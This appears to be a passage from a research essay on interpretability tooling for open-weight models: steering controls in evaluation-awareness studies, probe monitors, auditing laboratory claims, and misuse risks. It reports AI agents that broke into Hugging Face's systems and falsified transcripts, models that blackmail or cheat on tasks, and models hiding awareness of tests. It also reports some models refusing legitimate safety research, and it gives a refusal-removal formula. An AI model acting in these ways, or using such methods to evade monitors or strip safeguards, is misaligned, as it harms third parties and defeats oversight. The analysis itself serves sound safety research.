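AISI repeated the approach on GLM-5 and got a less reassuring result from its controls. The fullest account is an AI-generated article, Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, so its details need checking against AISI's own post. The team used the blackmail scenario and steered at all layers at once, as Anthropic had. One control vector, made from two sentences about placing a book on the top or bottom shelf, changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector designed to suppress evaluation awareness.

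Steering the model towards "bottom shelf" usually led to blackmail, but when steered towards "top shelf" it never blackmailed anyone and often wrote that it was in an evaluation. The team also tested it on mathematics and tool use to make sure that steering hadn't just damaged its general abilities.

The difference between Anthropic's random controls and AISI's bookshelf control may explain much of the disagreement. The residual stream in Llama-3.1-70B has 8,192 dimensions, and in a space that large a random direction has a typical cosine similarity of only about 0.01 with any given direction. A random vector therefore barely overlaps with the directions the model uses to represent tests or blackmail. The difference between two real sentences lies among directions that the model does use, and small overlaps can add up when researchers steer at every layer. Controls made from unrelated sentences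 are therefore a harder test, and a study that compares its vector only with random ones may overstate how specific the effect is.

According to Smith, the AISI team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real gaming, but wants more evidence before safety claims depend on them. Access to the weights therefore did not change the verdict on GLM-5's blackmail rate, but it did change the standard of evidence for everyone who uses the method, including Anthropic.

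Smaller checks of this kind cost very little. After the post *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* appeared on LessWrong, a reader replicated its results with code that Claude wrote, and published the code. The reader also removed the part that two steering directions had in common before using them. For directions e and c, with c of length one, this means replacing e with

e′ = e − (e · c) c

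If e = (0.8, 0.6) and c = (1, 0), then e′ = (0, 0.6), and steering with e′ no longer pushes the model along c. This step doesn't rule out another commenter's explanation, that Qwen may have learned to associate the word "human" with honest and cooperative conduct. Steering away from human graders would then make it behave worse whatever it believed about the grading.

### Probes as monitors of deployed models

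Probes can also monitor a model while it serves users. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that Anthropic already uses them as guardrails that flag problems before an answer reaches the user. A company that hosts an open-weight model can do the same because it has the weights. A linear probe on a vector of 8,192 numbers needs only 8,192 multiplications per token, about a ten-millionth of what a 70-billion-parameter model needs to process the token.

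A probe's detection rate means little unless its developer also publishes the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic. Suppose a probe catches 90 per cent of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones, and that one conversation in 10,000 is harmful. In a million conversations, the probe catches 90 of the 100 harmful ones but also flags 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. A host can't block users on that basis, but it can pass the 10,089 flagged conversations, about 1 per cent of the traffic, to a slower monitor.

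SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026) describes GAVEL, a research project whose developers want an open collection of detection rules like those that network defenders already exchange. GAVEL detects small "cognitive elements" in a model's activations, such as "create content" and "personal information", and combines them into logical rules. A phishing rule might require both elements at once. If each detector fires on 90 per cent of the relevant texts and 5 per cent of the others, and their errors are independent, both fire on 81 per cent of the relevant texts and 0.25 per cent of the others. Real errors probably overlap, so false alarms would fall by less. Rules are easy to share, but each model needs its own detectors because its activations differ from those of other models.

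Goodfire has extended the use of probes from monitoring models to training them. Ordinary training rewards a model for a right answer regardless of how it got there. In one experiment, Goodfire gave models mathematics puzzles and a file of answers that they were told not to open. After ordinary training, they opened it almost every time. Goodfire then lowered the reward when a probe detected this kind of cheating, which it says sharply reduced the behaviour. Booth reports that Goodfire has tested the method only on models about 1/300th the size of frontier systems. The method also makes the probe less useful as a monitor, since a model trained against it may learn to cheat in ways it misses. An auditor would want a second, separately trained probe to check the result.

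### Checking what laboratories report

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from aiming mainly for a full account of how neural networks work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now focuses on research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It wants to monitor misalignment that models don't put into words and find the causes of unwanted behaviour, while also doing some basic science.

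One of his reasons is that written reasoning is becoming a worse guide to what models compute. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is the growing need to investigate incidents, including cyberattacks by Claude models on real systems.

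Even without the weights, outsiders can test some of the claims that laboratories make about closed models. The table sorts the kinds of claims by what an outsider could do to test them.

| Claim about a closed model | Direct test from outside | Test by analogy on an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| It solves hard problems without written reasoning | Ask for immediate answers and measure accuracy | Not needed |
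| Its written reasoning leaves out what matters | Plant a hint in the prompt and see whether the model admits using it | Compare the text with activations |
| It recognises tests without mentioning them | Weak, because only behaviour is visible | Repeat the probe or oracle method |
| Steering against awareness exposes its real behaviour | None | Repeat with several kinds of control, as AISI did |
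| A probe catches a given share of misuse | Try to get past the guardrail, without knowing which filter responded | Train a similar probe and measure both error rates |

AISI has already confirmed the general trend. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published the day before Lindsey's post, its own pre-deployment tests indicate that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. This is stronger evidence than two companies' accounts of their own models, but it comes from pre-release access that few outsiders get, not from open tools.

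Privileged access also has limits. Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four frontier models sabotage safety research when working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. They found no confirmed case, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research. A model that recognised the test and hid its intentions would produce the same result, so the strength of the finding depends on how realistic the scenarios were.

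Conclusions about methods carry over from open models to closed ones better than conclusions about the models themselves. AISI's bookshelf result is a reason to distrust any steering study with weak controls, but it can't show that Claude's behaviour was an artefact, because Claude may organise its activations differently from GLM-5. Running the same behavioural tests on open and closed models can strengthen the comparison. Anthropic ran one set of simulations, covering harmful compliance and agentic misalignment, on closed models from four companies and on DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. If an open-weight model fails in the same way as a closed one, outsiders can look for the mechanism in the open model and then suggest what the laboratory should look for in its own.

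The investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows what outsiders lose when they can't run a model. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, spent six days at OpenAI finding out why its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts that they worked from a message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning. METR found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale, and it couldn't rule out better forgeries. It also couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. The words "activation" and "interpretability" don't appear in METR's 91-page report.

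With an open-weight model, investigators could have rerun the transcripts through the model and recorded its activations months after the event. If each transcript had 50,000 tokens, Goodfire's set-up for Kimi K2 Thinking would process all 1,300 in about 80 minutes on eight GPUs. The falsified passages would be a problem, because a model reading altered text computes different activations from the original ones. The attempt might also have taught the investigators little. Henry himself notes that Google DeepMind's interpretability team thinks most current techniques work poorly on large models that act over many steps, as in this incident.

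### Whether the tools help attackers

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues themselves warn that software such as nnsight could aid misuse. The clearest route is steering. If r is a direction of length one that a model uses when it refuses a request, then

h′ = h − (h · r) r

removes it from an activation, and the model refuses less. Any library that supports steering can do this, and the same subtraction can be built into the weights, so that the altered model runs in ordinary software. People have uploaded many open-weight models altered in this way. Interpretability research supplied the method, so the warning isn't hypothetical.

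The stakes also rise as open models improve. On cyber tasks, the best of them now match closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

The counterargument is that an attacker with the weights hardly needs such tools. Fine-tuning on a modest number of examples also removes refusals and requires no understanding of the model's internals. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, states in its assessment of GLM-5.2 that users who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards. A tool that removes refusals also adds nothing if the model doesn't refuse in the first place. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3, as released, refused none of its offensive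 tasks.

As a defence, probes protect only the services that run them, and an attacker who hosts a model privately will leave them out. Publishing the probes would help other hosts, but it would also let an attacker rewrite prompts on a private copy of the model until the probes no longer flagged them, then use those prompts on the public service.

The tools still seem to help defenders more than attackers at present, mainly because attackers can easily use fine-tuning instead. Auditors can't, because fine-tuning doesn't reveal a bookshelf effect or a model's hidden recognition that it is being tested. This judgement would change if someone showed that interpretability tools unlock a dangerous ability that fine-tuning can't, or unlock it with much less time and money. A direct comparison of the two methods on the same model, measured in hours and GPU costs, would be more useful than the general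 arguments both sides now rely on.

It also concerns only software. Whether companies should release the weights of very capable models is a larger question, and many participants have a stake in the answer. IBM reports that more than 20 technology firms, including Nvidia, Microsoft and IBM itself, signed an open letter asking US lawmakers not to restrict open-weight models prematurely. IBM presents its vLLM-Hook as an example of the control that open weights give customers.

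### The pull of the residual stream

The second dispute is about what researchers choose to study. vLLM-Lens reads and changes only the residual stream, and the public dictionaries for the largest models cover one layer each. The steering studies above also add vectors to activations and observe how the model's behaviour changes. A student who wants a result on a trillion-parameter model this year will probably train a probe or a steering vector, because the software makes that easy, rather than study which attention heads carried the information.

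A probe can detect that a model represents its situation as a test, but it can't show how the model reached that conclusion or whether the conclusion affected its behaviour. The bookshelf result may be an example of this problem. Researchers altered a vector that every later layer reads, and the model's behaviour changed, but they couldn't tell which of the many affected computations was responsible. Finding the cause would require patching individual attention heads and MLPs, which is possible in GLM-5 but takes much more work.

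The history of vLLM-Lens suggests the opposite, however. AISI's researchers had a question about behaviour in very large models, found no tool that would let them answer it, and built one that did only what they needed. The two best-known company teams have also turned towards practical methods, although they can write whatever software they like. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly, with empirical feedback on whether it was succeeding. Lindsey likewise gives present-day safety needs as a reason. If convenient public software were the main reason for the shift, teams with their own tools and full access to their models should have been the last to make it.

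Both accounts can be true of different people. Company teams choose a question and then build tools to answer it, while researchers with less engineering help tend to choose questions that existing tools can answer. The residual stream is also a sensible place to start, since everything one layer passes to the next goes through it. But studying only the residual stream is risky when the question is about causes, as in an incident investigation.

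Tool developers can reduce this pull by making the next step easier. interp-engine already offers access to 34 points in the model instead of one, and vLLM-Lens's developers say that coding agents can add new hooks to their plugin fairly easily. The fast engines still don't provide gradients, which is the larger obstacle to tracing circuits in a model as large as GLM-5.
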